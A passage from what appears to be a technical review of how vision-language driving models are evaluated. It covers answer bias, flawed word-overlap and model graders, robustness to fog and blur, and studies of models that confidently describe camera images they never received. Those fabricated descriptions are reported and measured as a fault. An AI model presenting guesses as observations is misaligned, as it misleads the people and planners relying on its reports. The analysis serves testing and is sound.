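| LLaVA-OneVision 8B | 78.3 | 74.5 | 81.5 | 32.6 | 44.2 |

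SmolVLM and PaliGemma have the same overall accuracy, but SmolVLM is 42 points less accurate when the right answer is yes than when it is no, while PaliGemma is about equally accurate in both cases. In a car, SmolVLM's bias toward no would suppress warnings, and Moondream's bias toward yes would produce false ones. The accuracy columns imply that about 46% of the right answers are yes, so always answering no would score about 54%.

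At junctions, the gap between yes and no items was less than 4 points for five of the models and 39.5 points for Moondream. Accuracy on hazard questions ranged from 34.0% for Moondream to 80.9% for InternVL3. On perception questions, which asked what was visible, it ranged only from 78.3% to 87.0%.

The nuScenes questions, about positions, predictions and plans, are less balanced. Their accuracy figures imply that only about a quarter of the correct answers are yes, though this estimate is rough because Gangisetty and colleagues exclude unclear replies, which differ by model. Always answering no would score about 75%, higher than five of the six models. The sixth, Qwen2.5-VL, scored 78.8% but was right on only 51.3% of the questions whose correct answer was yes.

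All six models also scored higher at night than on clear days. Gangisetty and colleagues suggest that "yes" is more often correct at night, for instance when the question is about headlights, so models that tend to say yes score higher. Moondream's scores of 80.2% at night and 36.6% on clear days fit this explanation, but SmolVLM tends to say no and still scored 10 points higher at night. The choice of scenes could also matter, since there were only 17 night images.

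#### Changing the weather

Gangisetty and colleagues tested whether models' answers depend on the image by making a foggy, a rainy and a snowy version of each of 24 clear daytime images. They counted how often a model's answer changed between the original and the edited image. The rate ranged from 13.4% for Moondream to 39.3% for PaliGemma, with a mean of 29.2%. They treat higher rates as better because dangerous weather should change driving decisions.

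But many answers should stay the same. Rain doesn't change whether the traffic light is red, though fog may change whether the driver should turn on the headlights. If the right answer changes in 30 of 100 pairs, a perfect model changes its answer in those 30, so the ideal rate is 30%. A model that changes its answer in 30 other pairs has the same rate and gives at least one wrong answer in each of those 60 pairs. The main paper doesn't report the share of pairs whose right answer changes, so PaliGemma's 39.3% could come from attention to the weather or from unstable answers.

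The paraphrases give a rough measure of how unstable the answers are. Moondream's answers were 80.0% consistent when only the wording changed, so rewording the question changed them about as much as changing the weather did. PaliGemma's were 80.9% consistent, but more of the change in its answers across weather conditions could be a real response to the weather.

A tester can get more from the same images by separating the pairs where the right answer changes from those where it stays the same. The model should get both versions right in the first group and keep its answer in the second. A person should also compare the images, especially the snowy ones made with Stable Diffusion, because an image generator can redraw or remove a distant pedestrian while adding snow.

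#### Adding "not"

Negated questions help identify models that respond to the topic but overlook the word "not". A model that ignores "not" gives the same answer to "should the driver stop?" and "should the driver not stop?", so it gets exactly one of them right. Moondream was right on 60.1% of the weather questions, so it would score 39.9% on the negated versions if it ignored "not" entirely. It scored 36.6%. LLaVA-OneVision would have scored 21.7% if it had ignored "not", but it scored 44.2%, so it must have responded to the word some of the time. Only Qwen2.5-VL did nearly as well on negated questions as on ordinary ones, and its accuracy on the negated nuScenes questions was still just 56.8%.

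Failing on negation is mainly a language fault, because a model could read the image correctly and still mishandle "not". English speakers also differ on what "no" means in reply to "should the driver not stop?". Negation is more useful for balancing a test. If every question appears with its opposite, a model that always says yes gets exactly half right.

#### The blank-image results

Accuracy with a blank image would be the most direct evidence of whether these models really look at the road, the question in the study's title. The main paper describes strong performance without images but gives no accuracy figures, leaving further detail to the supplement. It includes examples of models recommending an action confidently or refusing inconsistently. These come from a second stage, in which four of the models explained their answers to questions chosen because models had failed on them, so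 they illustrate the fault but can't show how common it is. The main paper's evidence is strongest for the yes/no bias, and anyone citing the study for the effect of removing the image would need the numbers from the supplement.

### Word-overlap scores reward the template

Free-text answers can't be matched to a multiple-choice option, so many driving benchmarks compare their wording with a reference answer. BLEU counts short runs of words that the two texts share. ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. Dividing the length of that series by the number of words in the answer gives precision (P), and dividing it by the number of words in the reference gives recall (R). ROUGE-L then combines the two, commonly as 2PR / (P + R).

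Suppose the reference answer is "There is a red light to the front of the ego vehicle", which has 12 words. The answer "There is a green light to the front of the ego vehicle" shares 11 of them in order, so it scores 0.92. "The signal ahead has turned red, so stop" has eight words and shares only one in order, so it scores 0.10. The wrong answer scores about nine times as high as the right one because it copies the reference's sentence pattern.

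DriveLM-Agent, which was fine-tuned on a small dataset, had the highest ROUGE-L score in DriveBench, at about 0.55, but the model grader placed it behind GPT-4o and Qwen2-VL-72B on prediction questions. GPT-4o, whose answers were longer, scored lower on ROUGE-L than most other models. Xie and colleagues conclude that much of the gain from fine-tuning on that dataset comes from learning the answer template.

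Jiang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Structured Labeling Enables Faster Vision-Language Models for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, found a similar mismatch. On their perception questions, DriveLM scored higher on language metrics than their own model, FastDrive, but had lower accuracy. Their solution is to replace sentences with fixed fields. Each object has fields for its camera, bounding box and future state, such as "turn left" or "stop", and each decision has one steering value and one speed value. Software can then check each field exactly, so writing style doesn't affect the score.

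Fixed fields don't prevent guessing, though. The traffic-light field allows green, yellow and red, and the time field allows daytime and night. Neither allows "cannot tell", so a model that follows the format has to guess when the image is black. Testers who adopt this format should add that option to every field.

### Model graders that get no picture

A model grader can recognize that two differently worded answers mean the same thing, which word overlap can't. DriveBench uses GPT-3.5-turbo as its grader. Its rubric for open perception questions gives 20 points each for the right action, the right motion and clarity, 15 each for fitting the driving context and situational awareness, and 10 for grammar. So 30 of the 100 points are for style, in the form of clarity and grammar. The points for action and motion are also a poor fit for questions that ask for a list of important objects.

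The grader receives only text, consisting of the answer, the reference and, for some question types, the question and a description of the object. Its prompt has no field for the condition of the image, so it cannot distinguish an answer based on the image from an unsupported one. On multiple-choice questions, a lucky guess gets all 50 points for the right option, while an abstention gets none of them, even when the image is black.

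Several of the printed examples show the effect. Each row compares two scores for the same kind of question.

| Model and question | First answer | Second answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-72B: is a car turning? | Clear image: 75 | Black image: 75 |
| Qwen2-VL-72B: what action should follow from an object behind and to the left? | Clear image: 43 | Black image: 77 |
| Qwen2-VL-72B: which objects matter first? | Clear image: 58 | Snow: 81 |
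| GPT-4o: what actions are safe? | Normal light, "slow down": 75 | Dark, "prepare to steer right": 86 |

In the first row, both answers got 10 of the 15 points for awareness of environmental conditions, although neither explanation mentioned any such conditions. In the second, the reference action was to keep going at the same speed, yet the grader praised the black-image answer, which guessed that there was a pedestrian, for accurately identifying the need to slow down or stop. In the last row, the two answers are for different scenes, and the reference action in both was to turn left. Xie and colleagues point out that steering right in the dark scene could have hit a white sedan, while slowing down on the empty road was harmless.

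The grader sometimes worked, giving GPT-4o's answer about the object hidden by bit errors 80 points, compared with 100 when the image was clear. Xie and colleagues chose these examples to illustrate problems, so the examples don't show how often the grader fails.

#### The same answer at 86, 65 and 60

One experiment kept the model's answer fixed and changed the information given to the grader. The reference answer was again to keep going at the same speed because there was no safety issue, but the model's answer described a large truck blocking the road and advised slowing down or stopping.

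| Text given to the grader, besides the rubric | Points for the action, out of 40 | Total out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Reference and answer | 35 | 86 |
| The same, plus the question | 25 | 65 |
| The same, plus a description of the object | 20 | 60 |

More context brought the score closer to what the answer deserved. But even with the full context, the grader gave half the action points to an answer that contradicted the reference. In another example, the same answer scored 73 with one prompt and 92 with another, so a score from a model grader means little without the full prompt.

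#### Sixty points for a generic list

In the scene with water on the lens, most models wrote generic lists that someone could produce without seeing the image. GPT-4o and Qwen2-VL each got 60 points, LLaVA-NeXT got 58 and DriveLM-Agent got 40.

The same four models got the same scores on every line of the rubric in the scene with lost frames. GPT-4o's list of visible objects and LLaVA-NeXT's partly invented one differed by only 2 points, both for grammar. The repeated scores could come from a copying error in the figures, or the grader may give most lists of this kind about 60 points. Either way, the printed scores are no evidence that the grader can distinguish observed objects from invented ones.

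The scores for people show that the grader also did not always follow the rubric. People chose options without explaining them, so they could earn at most 50 points per question. With 93.3% right, their average could not exceed 46.7, but the published figure is 47.7. Under fog the limit was 16.7 and the published figure is 18.3. These differences are small, but calculating the scores with a fixed formula would have avoided them.

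### Graders that call on fixed checks

Newer models are not necessarily better graders. In *DriveJudge*, Sun, Xie and colleagues (2026) asked people whether short clips of human driving were reasonable in context, then tested whether automatic scores agreed. They chose clips that had scored badly under an existing set of driving rules. A sensible driver may break a lane-keeping rule, for example, to pass an obstacle.

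AUC measures agreement as the probability that a reasonable clip gets a higher score than an unreasonable one, where 50% is chance. GPT-5.4 had an AUC of 48.6% and Gemini 3.1 had an AUC of 56.6% when they graded the clips directly. The fixed rules alone had an AUC of 57.7%.

GPT-5.4's plain accuracy was much higher, at 76.7%, but a grader that approved every clip would have scored the same, because 76.7% of the test clips were reasonable. Label bias can inflate a grader's accuracy as well as a driving model's.

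DriveJudge, the system that Sun and colleagues propose, divides the work. A VLM decides which rules apply to the scene, and ordinary software calculates how well the car followed them. The final score is

S = Σ gwₛs / Σ gwₛ

where s is the score on one rule from 0 to 1, wₛ is that rule's weight, and g is the VLM's judgement of whether the rule applies. Suppose a car passes an obstacle safely, with scores of 1 for avoiding collisions, 1 for progress and 0 for keeping its lane. With equal weights its score is 0.67. If the VLM sets g to 0 for lane keeping, the score rises to 1.

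The larger version of DriveJudge reached an AUC of 78.9%. Training on similar human labels, which GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 didn't have, may explain part of this. But a classifier that Sun and colleagues also fine-tuned reached only 58.4%, so the division of work also seems to matter.

DriveJudge grades driving, not written answers, and it receives object boxes and lane maps along with the camera images, so its result doesn't prove that a text grader works. The same division of work could still help with text. A language model would split an answer into separate claims, such as "a pedestrian is on the left" and "the light is red". Software would compare each claim with the labels and with a record of what people could still make out in the degraded image. The language model would not have to choose a total score out of 100. This design needs its own validation, because the language model can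 miss or misread a claim when it splits the answer.

### Checklist

For the question set:

1. Publish the number of items for each right answer, separately for every task and format.
2. Report the best constant guess beside each accuracy figure, and accuracy for each right answer.
3. Train a text-only classifier on part of the set and report its score on the rest. Balance the answers within each camera and image region if it beats the constant guess.
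4. Have people confirm that the supplied frames answer each question. Don't let a model under test, or a close relative, choose the items.
5. Include pairs with the same question and different right answers, and give credit only when both replies are right.
6. For edited images, record which answers should change and which should stay the same.
7. Offer "cannot tell" as an option, and label the items for which it is the right one.

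For the grader:

1. Use exact matching wherever the format allows it, and leave only the remaining free text to a model.
2. Publish the grader's name, version, full prompt and rubric, and keep style out of the safety score.
3. Tell the grader which images were degraded or missing, and what people could still see in them.
4. Submit one generic answer, such as "watch for vehicles, pedestrians and traffic signals", to every question. Its average is the score a model can earn without looking.
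5. Submit right answers taken from other scenes. If their scores stay high, the grader is rewarding plausibility.
6. Submit abstentions for clear and black images, and check that the grader penalizes only the first group.
7. Have at least two people grade a random sample without knowing the model or the image condition. Report how often the grader agrees with them, separately for good and bad answers.

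## Why a model describes a scene it was not shown

If a driving model describes a car when its camera image is black, the description can only come from the question, the rest of the prompt, and what the model learned in training. Telling these sources apart is useful because each has a different remedy.

### What remains without the image

For a question q, an image v and a possible answer a, a VLM computes p(a | q, v). Without the image, the best available estimate is an average over all the images that could have come with the question:

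p(a | q) = Σ p(a | q, v) × p(v | q)

The sum is over possible images, and p(v | q) is the probability of image v given question q. When a question asks about an object near the middle of the front camera's view, most images that fit the question show a vehicle going ahead, so "going ahead" gets most of the probability.

A real model computes p(a | q, black) rather than this average, and if training included few black pictures, the two results need not match. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* assumes that a model behaves roughly as if it did the averaging, and so answers about the most typical image for the question. DriveBench's results fit that assumption for only some models. With black images, LLaVA-NeXT, Phi-3 and Qwen2-VL-72B each got less than 35% of the perception questions right, below the 50% that always answering "going ahead" would have scored.

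### A good guess is not an observation

Suppose that c1 is turning, but that 80% of vehicles at its position go ahead and only 20% turn. The prior odds are then 4 to 1 in favor of going ahead. Bayes' rule multiplies these odds by how much more likely the image is if c1 is going ahead than if it is turning.

| Front-camera image | How the image bears on the answer | Odds, ahead to turning | Probability of going ahead |
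|---|---|---|---|
| Clear, with a flashing indicator | 20 times as likely if c1 is turning | 4 to 20 | 17% |
| Foggy, with a slightly angled outline | Twice as likely if c1 is turning | 4 to 2 | 67% |
| Black | Equally likely either way | 4 to 1 | 80% |

"Going ahead" is the best guess in fog, so a model that has to answer is right to choose it. The model is more confident with a black image than with a foggy one because the black image contains no evidence against the model's prior. High confidence on a black image therefore doesn't have to mean that the model has miscalculated.

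The model's mistake is to report the guess as something in the picture. "c1 is going ahead, with no indicator lit" implies that the image is evidence for going ahead, but the foggy image suggests a turn and the black one gives no evidence either way. "Most vehicles here go ahead, but the outline suggests a turn" would accurately report the same 67%.

The best guess can also be a poor basis for action. Suppose that failing to prepare for a turn carries a penalty of 10 and slowing down unnecessarily carries a penalty of 1. In fog, the expected penalty is 0.33 × 10 = 3.3 for carrying on and 0.67 × 1 = 0.67 for slowing down. With the black image, the expected penalties are 2 and 0.8. The car should slow down in both cases, but a planner that receives only the words "going ahead" cannot calculate this.

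Shin, Kim and Kim (2026) note in *Suppressing the Shortcut Hidden Behind the Gains of VideoLLM Fine-Tuning* that combining a learned prior with visual evidence may not be a defect in Bayesian terms. In their view, it depends on whether the learned pattern still holds outside the training data and whether the visual evidence still affects the answer.

### Describing images that were never sent

The best-known study of this behaviour, *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, March 2026), covers general and medical images, not driving. *Mirage* defines a mirage as an answer that describes, without any sign of uncertainty, an image the model never received. The study tested 2025 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5.

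The Phantom-0 question set has 200 open-ended questions in 20 categories, such as "What is the license plate number shown?" Researchers sent models each question without an image and, in the main test, without further instructions. Gemini 3 Pro replied that the plate was BYR 3342, from Texas. On average, the models gave confident descriptions of the missing images more than 60% of the time. When the researchers added a common evaluation instruction to base statements on the visual evidence, that rate rose to between 90% and 100% for most models.

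GPT-5 received only the reply and judged whether it mentioned a missing image or showed uncertainty. Every other reply counted as a mirage. This would include a vague answer with no visual details, so the rates may be somewhat high.

The same models detected missing images more often in the companies' chat apps than through their APIs. Adding the line "Number of attachments: 1" removed most of that advantage. This matters for cars because driving software may send a fixed prompt that lists its cameras whether or not their frames arrived.

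Asadi and colleagues also tested four of the models on six public benchmarks, three medical and three general, with and without the images. On average, the models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy without the images. That figure includes answers a model could get right by chance. On a four-option test, a model that scores 75% with images would keep a third of that score by guessing at random.

Results also vary widely around the average. Counts from another part of the paper show that GPT-5.1 correctly answered 829 of 1,730 questions (48%) without images on MMMU-Pro, a test of college-level subjects, compared with 76% with images. On a microscopy test, Gemini 3 Pro scored 32% without images and 69% with them, so it kept less than half of its accuracy. Asadi and colleagues write that accuracy without images always exceeded the amount the images added. The microscopy scores contradict this,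 because images added 37 points, although those scores may come from a separate run. Asadi and colleagues don't claim that the models never use images.

### The effect of being told to guess

Asadi and colleagues then gave GPT-5.1 the same questions, but told it that the image had been removed and asked for its best guess with a reason. Accuracy fell on all three benchmarks. On MMMU-Pro, the model did worse in 23 of 30 subjects, better in five and the same in two.

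One proposed explanation is that the model works in two different ways. When told to guess, it reasons cautiously from the question. When it proceeds as though an image were there, it also uses hidden patterns in the benchmark. The result fits this explanation, but it comes from one model, and the added instruction also asked for a written reason, which may have affected the answers. The experiment did not measure the model's internal processing.

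Telling a model that the image is missing can lead testers to underestimate how many questions it would otherwise get right without the image. *GeoDrive-Bench* uses a prompt that does this, so its models might have lost less accuracy without images if the prompt had not mentioned that the images were missing. Running the test with and without that statement would settle this. A lower score when the prompt mentions the missing image isn't worse behaviour, since a model that has been told is in a better position to say it is guessing.

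### What probes recover from internal states

A model might also ignore an image it did receive, which is harder to detect because the answer looks normal. In *Mirage Probes* (June 2026), Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues looked for signs of this inside two open models, Ovis2.5-2B and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL, using medical and college-level questions.

They ran each question with and without its image and labelled the answer given with the image:

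- **Mirage-like:** both runs gave the same answer, in similar words (a similarity above 0.7 on a scale that ignores word order).
- **Non-mirage-like:** the run without the image expressed uncertainty about the missing picture, or stated that it could not answer.
- **Ambiguous:** the run without the image gave a confident answer, but the other run differed in answer or wording. They left these out.

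They then trained small classifiers, called probes, to predict the label from the model's internal numbers. To stop the probes from relying on a question's topic, they paraphrased each question four times and looked for pairs of wordings where one produced a mirage-like answer and the other didn't. The image and the meaning stayed the same within each pair.

On balanced test sets, where chance is 50%, simple probes on the state passed between layers reached 72% to 75% accuracy on radiology questions and 57% to 68% on the other two sets. A classifier that used only the words of the answers reached 45% to 67%. So the internal states seem to contain some information about the label beyond the wording, although the margin is small in some cases and one of the sets had only 18 examples for Ovis.

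Another type of probe used the difference between the internal states with and without the image, and reached 96% to 97% on the radiology questions. Part of that score may reflect only how similar the two answers are, because the label depends on whether they have similar words, and the internal states include those for the words of the answer. Similar answers tend to produce similar states, whatever the model did with the image.

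As with any comparison between answers with and without the image, a match doesn't show that the model ignored the image. Matches would be very common in driving, because "going ahead" is often both the right answer and the usual guess. Ben-Levi and colleagues acknowledge that their labels may be noisy and their results are correlational. They also hypothesize that there are two kinds of mirage, one in which the model answers from text patterns and one in which it builds a false image internally. Testing this would require experiments that alter the model's internal states.

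### Weighing the causes

#### Knowledge from pretraining

Models learn a lot about roads before they are trained to drive. The general-purpose models GPT-4o and Qwen2-VL-7B both kept their DriveBench perception scores when given black images. This is direct evidence that a model can produce passable driving answers without seeing the road, even if it has not been fine-tuned for driving.

It is harder to say what kind of knowledge the models used. DriveLM and nuScenes are public, so parts of them could have been in the pretraining data. Asadi and colleagues found that just naming the benchmark in the prompt raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on two medical and scientific tests, which suggests that it had learned something about the benchmarks themselves.

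Pretraining explains the content of an answer better than it explains why the model answers at all. Larger models should have stronger priors, yet *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* found that larger Qwen2.5-VL models were less likely to answer as if a black or wrong image were valid. The 7-billion-parameter model did so 45.0% of the time, the 32-billion model 38.6% and the 72-billion model 28.1%.

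#### Training that never rewards "I cannot see"

Training penalizes a model less the more probability it gives to the correct answer. Ignoring the image increases the average penalty by at least the amount of information the image adds to the question. Suppose a question has two possible answers, "going ahead" is correct 80% of the time, and the image always determines the answer. Ignoring the image then adds at least 0.72 bits to the average penalty. If "going ahead" is correct 95% of the time, that minimum falls to 0.29 bits, so the incentive to use the image shrinks as answers become more predictable. If no training example has a missing image, training doesn't penalize any response to one.

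The experiments in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* suggest that the lack of examples of declining matters more than the weak incentive. One experiment trained the part of Qwen2.5-VL-7B that converts image features into tokens. The training taught it to match questions with the right images but included no examples of declining, and the problem got worse, with the rate rising from 45.0% to 72.6%. Further experiments fine-tuned the same model's language model on different sets of examples. The table shows how often the model then answered as if the image were valid.

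| Fine-tuning examples | Black image | Wrong image of the same kind |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 72.4% | 37.2% |
| Valid images only | 100% | 93.6% |
| Valid and black images | 0% | 91.6% |
| Valid images, some with unanswerable questions | 91.2% | 72.0% |
| Valid, black and two kinds of wrong images | 0% | 17.0% |

Fine-tuning only on valid images removed almost all of the model's tendency to decline. Teaching it to refuse unanswerable questions didn't fix this. Teaching it to decline black images did not make it decline wrong ones, and it also led the model to decline 22.2% of questions with valid images.

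These images were documents, scans and everyday scenes, but a similar study covers driving. *Benchmarking Evidence Sufficiency in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* fine-tuned two models on 13,215 driving questions. Each question appeared once with enough camera frames to answer it and once without some of the necessary evidence, and the models were trained to abstain on the second version. The share of unsupported answers fell from 30.42% to 0.42% for Gemma-4-12B and from 50.74% to 1.70% for Qwen3-VL-8B. Accuracy with sufficient evidence rose by 14 and 29 points, respectively.

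This is the strongest evidence from driving for any of the causes, because the researchers changed the training and measured the effect. It shows that suitable training examples can remove the behaviour, but it doesn't quite prove that a lack of them caused it. None of the frames were degraded, and the test withheld evidence in the same way as the training, so the result doesn't establish that these models would abstain in fog.

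#### Prompts that assume an image

The question "what is the moving status of c1 in the front camera?" only makes sense if the camera works and c1 is in view. When Qwen2.5-VL-7B was instructed to answer directly, the share of black or wrong images it treated as valid rose from 44.7% to 89.9%. After the model was trained on examples of declining to answer, the same instruction made little difference (13.9% and 15.6%).

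In a driving study, Xie and colleagues found that most models became less accurate when the question named the corruption, and that some replied that they could not tell. So the wording of the prompt changes how a model responds to a corrupted image. But naming the corruption also gives the model new information, so this doesn't test the effect of the presupposition alone.

#### Fine-tuning on templated answers

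A model fine-tuned on driving data can learn the answer templates along with the task, as DriveLM-Agent seems to have done. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (2025) fine-tuned a text-only model on the questions from several general-purpose visual benchmarks. The model's accuracy rose by 17.9 and 13.1 points on two template-based benchmarks but hardly changed on MMMU, which is not built from templates.

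Shin and colleagues show that fine-tuning can teach a model to guess answers without the video even when guessable questions are removed beforehand. They discarded every video question that the original Qwen2.5-VL-7B could reliably answer from its text, and fine-tuned the model on the rest. Its accuracy without the video still rose from 19.3% to 49.8%, while its accuracy with the video rose from 49.1% to 89.6%. On a different benchmark, fine-tuning left accuracy with the video at 61.1% but raised accuracy without it from 21.3% to 38.3%. The effect appeared in all seven models they tried, from the first pass through the data. A modified training method that blocked changes to the model's handling of text kept nearly all of the gain with video and much less of the gain without it, so guessing from the text isn't an inevitable result of learning the task.

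Driving models show signs of the same thing. *Vision-Language-Action Autonomous Driving Agent with Language-based Memory* (2026) fine-tuned a small Alpamayo 2 model on multiple-choice questions about clips that mostly last about 8 seconds. One version had no memory and received only four frames, a tenth of a second apart. It still got 98.1% right on questions of the type it had trained on, some of which ask what the car did throughout the clip. GPT-5.6 Luna, the OpenAI model that wrote the questions, got 94.3% with the full video.

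On questions of a different type, the Alpamayo model's accuracy fell to 58.0% and GPT-5.6 Luna's to 90.4%. Some of Alpamayo's larger drop is expected, because these questions are about events the four frames don't show. The near-perfect score on the familiar type is more suspicious. The paper attributes it to memorized patterns but doesn't report results for the same questions without images.

*The Blind Spot of Adaptation* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares driving models with the general models they were built from on 1,000 unusual road scenes. InternVL3-8B scored 55.2 out of 100 for mentioning the important objects, while RecogDrive-8B, a driving model based on it, scored 41.3. Mao and colleagues attribute the drop to overfitting to the phrasing of the training questions. But the score counts only objects that the model mentions, so a model that has learned to give shorter answers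 would also lose points. The result supports the idea that fine-tuning for driving can weaken visual grounding, but all the images were intact, so it doesn't show what happens when the image is missing.

No one seems to have published a test comparing how a driving model and its base model answer the same questions about black images. A tester with access to both models can run one, and can separate the other causes by keeping the images black and changing one thing at a time.

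| What to change | What a large difference suggests |
|---|---|
| Remove the references to images and the demand for an answer from the prompt | The prompt was encouraging unsupported answers |
| Replace the driving model with its base model | Driving fine-tuning changed the behaviour |
| Rewrite the questions and options in a new format | The model was relying on learned templates |
| Fine-tune a copy on matched examples, with abstention as the target for black images | Training on such examples can correct the behaviour |

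## Telling real robustness from guessing when the image is only degraded

When every pixel is black, a correct answer about the road has to be a guess. A foggy or blurred image still shows part of the scene, so a correct answer may come from what remains visible, the language prior, or both. If a model scores 60% with clear images and 58% in fog, the fog may have left enough of the scene visible to answer, or the model may have been answering without using the image at all. Testing the model again with the image removed separates the two cases.

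### How much the image adds

Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026), in *VLM-RobustBench*, turn this comparison into two numbers. *Visual gain* is accuracy with clear images minus accuracy without images. *Relative corruption error* is the share of that gain that a corruption takes away:

relative corruption error = (clear − corrupted) / (clear − no image)

When corruption removes 0% of the accuracy a model gains from images, the model scores as well as it does on clean images. At 100%, it scores the same as it would without an image, and above 100% it scores worse. Suppose two models both fall from 60% to 58% in fog. If the first scores 30% without images, it has lost 2 of the 30 points it gained from them, or 7%. If the second scores 57% without images, it has lost 2 of 3 points, or 67%.

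*GeoDrive-Bench* reports all three scores for four models, on 5,053 multiple-choice questions from six countries. Its degraded images all have the same level of Gaussian blur, comparable to level 3 of 5 in ImageNet-C, a widely used set of image corruptions. The first three numeric columns give accuracy in percent when the model answers directly, and the last two are calculated from them.

| Model | Clear | Blurred | No image | Visual gain | Share of gain lost to blur |
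|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-12B | 60.1 | 56.9 | 45.5 | 14.6 | 22% |
| InternVL3-8B | 61.0 | 58.9 | 48.5 | 12.5 | 17% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 58.8 | 57.0 | 47.2 | 11.7 | 16% |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 42.2 | 43.1 | 40.5 | 1.6 | not meaningful |

Under blur, the first three models kept about four fifths of the points that the image had added to their scores, so their steady scores reflect real use of the image. *GeoDrive-Bench* suggests that they rely on the coarse layout of a scene and rarely on fine detail. LLaVA-1.6-7B's score was just as steady, but the image had added only 1.6 points, which is within the margin of error, so there was almost no gain for blur to reduce.

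All four models scored 41% to 49% without images, compared with 25% for random guessing. *GeoDrive-Bench* attributes part of this to cautious defaults, because slowing down or yielding is often the right answer to a prediction or planning question, whatever the picture shows.

The no-image prompt behind these figures mentions the missing image, so a fairer comparison uses a second prompt, which asks for step-by-step reasoning about the image and has the same wording in every condition. With that prompt, the three stronger models lost 13 to 17 points of accuracy without the image. Under blur, InternVL3-8B lost 4.1 points, Gemma3-12B lost 1.7 and Qwen3-VL-8B gained 0.4. LLaVA-1.6-7B lost 6.3 points without the image and 3.2 under blur, so its answers depend on the image under some prompts, although the paper describes its accuracy as flat to within about two points.

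A question-by-question comparison is more exact than these averages. The tester selects the questions that a model gets right with the clear image and wrong with no image, then counts how many the model still gets right in fog.

### When the fog is too thin

A model with a large visual gain may hold steady in fog because the tester's fog was too thin to matter. Fauzan and Surya (2026), in *How Murky Before a VLM Knows It Cannot See?*, graded fog by visibility in metres instead of by numbered levels. Their software estimates the distance z to each point in a photograph and keeps this fraction of its original light:

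t = e^(−3.912 z / V)

Grey haze replaces part of the light from an object. An object 14 metres away keeps 37% of its contrast when the visibility V is 55 metres, but only 3% when V is 15.6 metres.

Fauzan and Surya asked five small open models to identify a boxed object in 1,000 everyday photographs, choosing from four options. Qwen3-VL-2B got 99% right with clear images. In fog, it got 97% right at 62.5 metres, 74% at 15.6 metres, 38% at 7.8 metres and 25% at 3.9 metres. It got 26% right with a blank grey image and 29% with the pixels of an unrelated photograph, so the text and the box helped very little on their own. By the measure above, fog removed about a third of the visual gain at 15.6 metres and more than four fifths at 7.8 metres.

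Fauzan and Surya then placed ImageNet-C's five fog levels on the same scale by matching the contrast that remains at each level. The mildest level corresponds to a median visibility of 110 metres and the most severe to 55 metres, and all five models stayed within 5 points of their clear-image accuracy at every level. A developer could therefore truthfully report that a model withstands ImageNet-C's highest fog level without having tested any fog thick enough to cause errors. The visibility values depend on distance estimates that they could not verify, but the accuracy figures at the five levels don't depend on those estimates.

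The standard fog effect is also equally thick at all distances, while real fog hides distant objects first. This makes it a poor test for driving, where the car that matters may be 60 metres ahead.

### Damage that looks mild

People can't reliably judge by eye which corruptions will hurt a model. Saxena and colleagues applied 49 kinds of image change, most of them at three strengths, to questions from two general benchmarks. On MMBench, where the image adds an average of 46.7 points, the mildest setting of "glass blur", which rearranges pixels locally, lowered scores by 8.1 points on average. The strongest JPEG compression lowered the scores of the Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5 models by less than 1 point. Turning the image upside down lowered scores by 10.3 points, and the strongest setting of the "upsample" resampling operation lowered them by up to 34 points, or on average about two thirds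 of what the image adds.

More severe corruption did not always make the questions harder. For the Qwen3-VL models, glass blur lowered scores by 7.0 points at low severity and 4.1 points at high severity. A model that passes a severe version of a corruption may therefore still fail a milder one. The ICML 2026 version of *VLM-RobustBench*, which covers 15 models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, reaches the same conclusion.

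Saxena and colleagues suspect that some kinds of degradation reduce accuracy more than others because vision encoders divide an image into small patches. Glass blur and resampling disturb the pattern inside each patch, while compression and changes in brightness mostly leave it in place. The researchers did not test this explanation. If a car's software resizes camera frames before passing them to the model, a tester should include that step, because ordinary resampling may reduce accuracy more than bad weather does.

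Their results also show where relative corruption error becomes unreliable. On MMMU-Pro, Qwen3-VL-4B gained only 7.1 points from the images, and its average corruption error was −6.8%, so it did slightly better with damaged images. Saxena and colleagues take this to confirm that the model barely relies on the images there. But random variation could produce the same figure, because the error is divided by such a small gain.

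Measuring how far a corruption shifts a model's internal image features cannot replace scoring the model's output. *Task-Aligned Stability Analysis of Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving Hazard Detection* compared the two on BDD100K road scenes, using CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a piece of text. Some corruptions changed the hazard score substantially while shifting the image features only modestly.

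### Five models and four kinds of damage

Mammen and colleagues tested three general models (Qwen3.5-9B, Gemma4-E4B and LLaVA-OneVision-7B) and two driving models (DriveFusionQA-4B and NVIDIA's Alpamayo-1.5-10B). They used four question sets:

- **DrivingVQA:** 1,000 multiple-choice questions from French driving theory tests.
- **NuScenes-QA-mini:** 1,117 open questions about which objects are present, how many there are and what they are doing. GPT-4 helps to grade the answers.
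- **STRIDE-QA Bench:** 1,000 numerical questions about the scene. An answer counts as right if its distance is within 25% of the true value and its heading within 10 degrees.
- **Open Spatial Reasoning:** 50 multiple-choice questions about three-dimensional positions in the view of a single camera.

The software made four damaged copies of each image. In the formulas, I is a pixel's original brightness, from 0 to 255, and I′ is its new brightness.

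| Corruption | Formula | Drawn at random for each image |
|---|---|---|
| Glare | I′ = I + 255α × e^(−d² / 2r²), capped at 255, where d is the distance from the glare's centre | Centre; radius r from 150 to 300 pixels; strength α from 1.0 to 1.5 |
| Fog | I′ = (1 − α)I + 255αM, where M is smooth noise from 0 to 1 | Opacity α from 0.4 to 0.8 |
| Motion blur | I′ = the average of k neighbouring pixels in the same row | k from 15 to 34 |
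| Lens occlusion | I′ = (1 − M)I + M × blurred I, where M is 1 inside the ellipses and 0 outside | Two to four ellipses, with random positions and angles |

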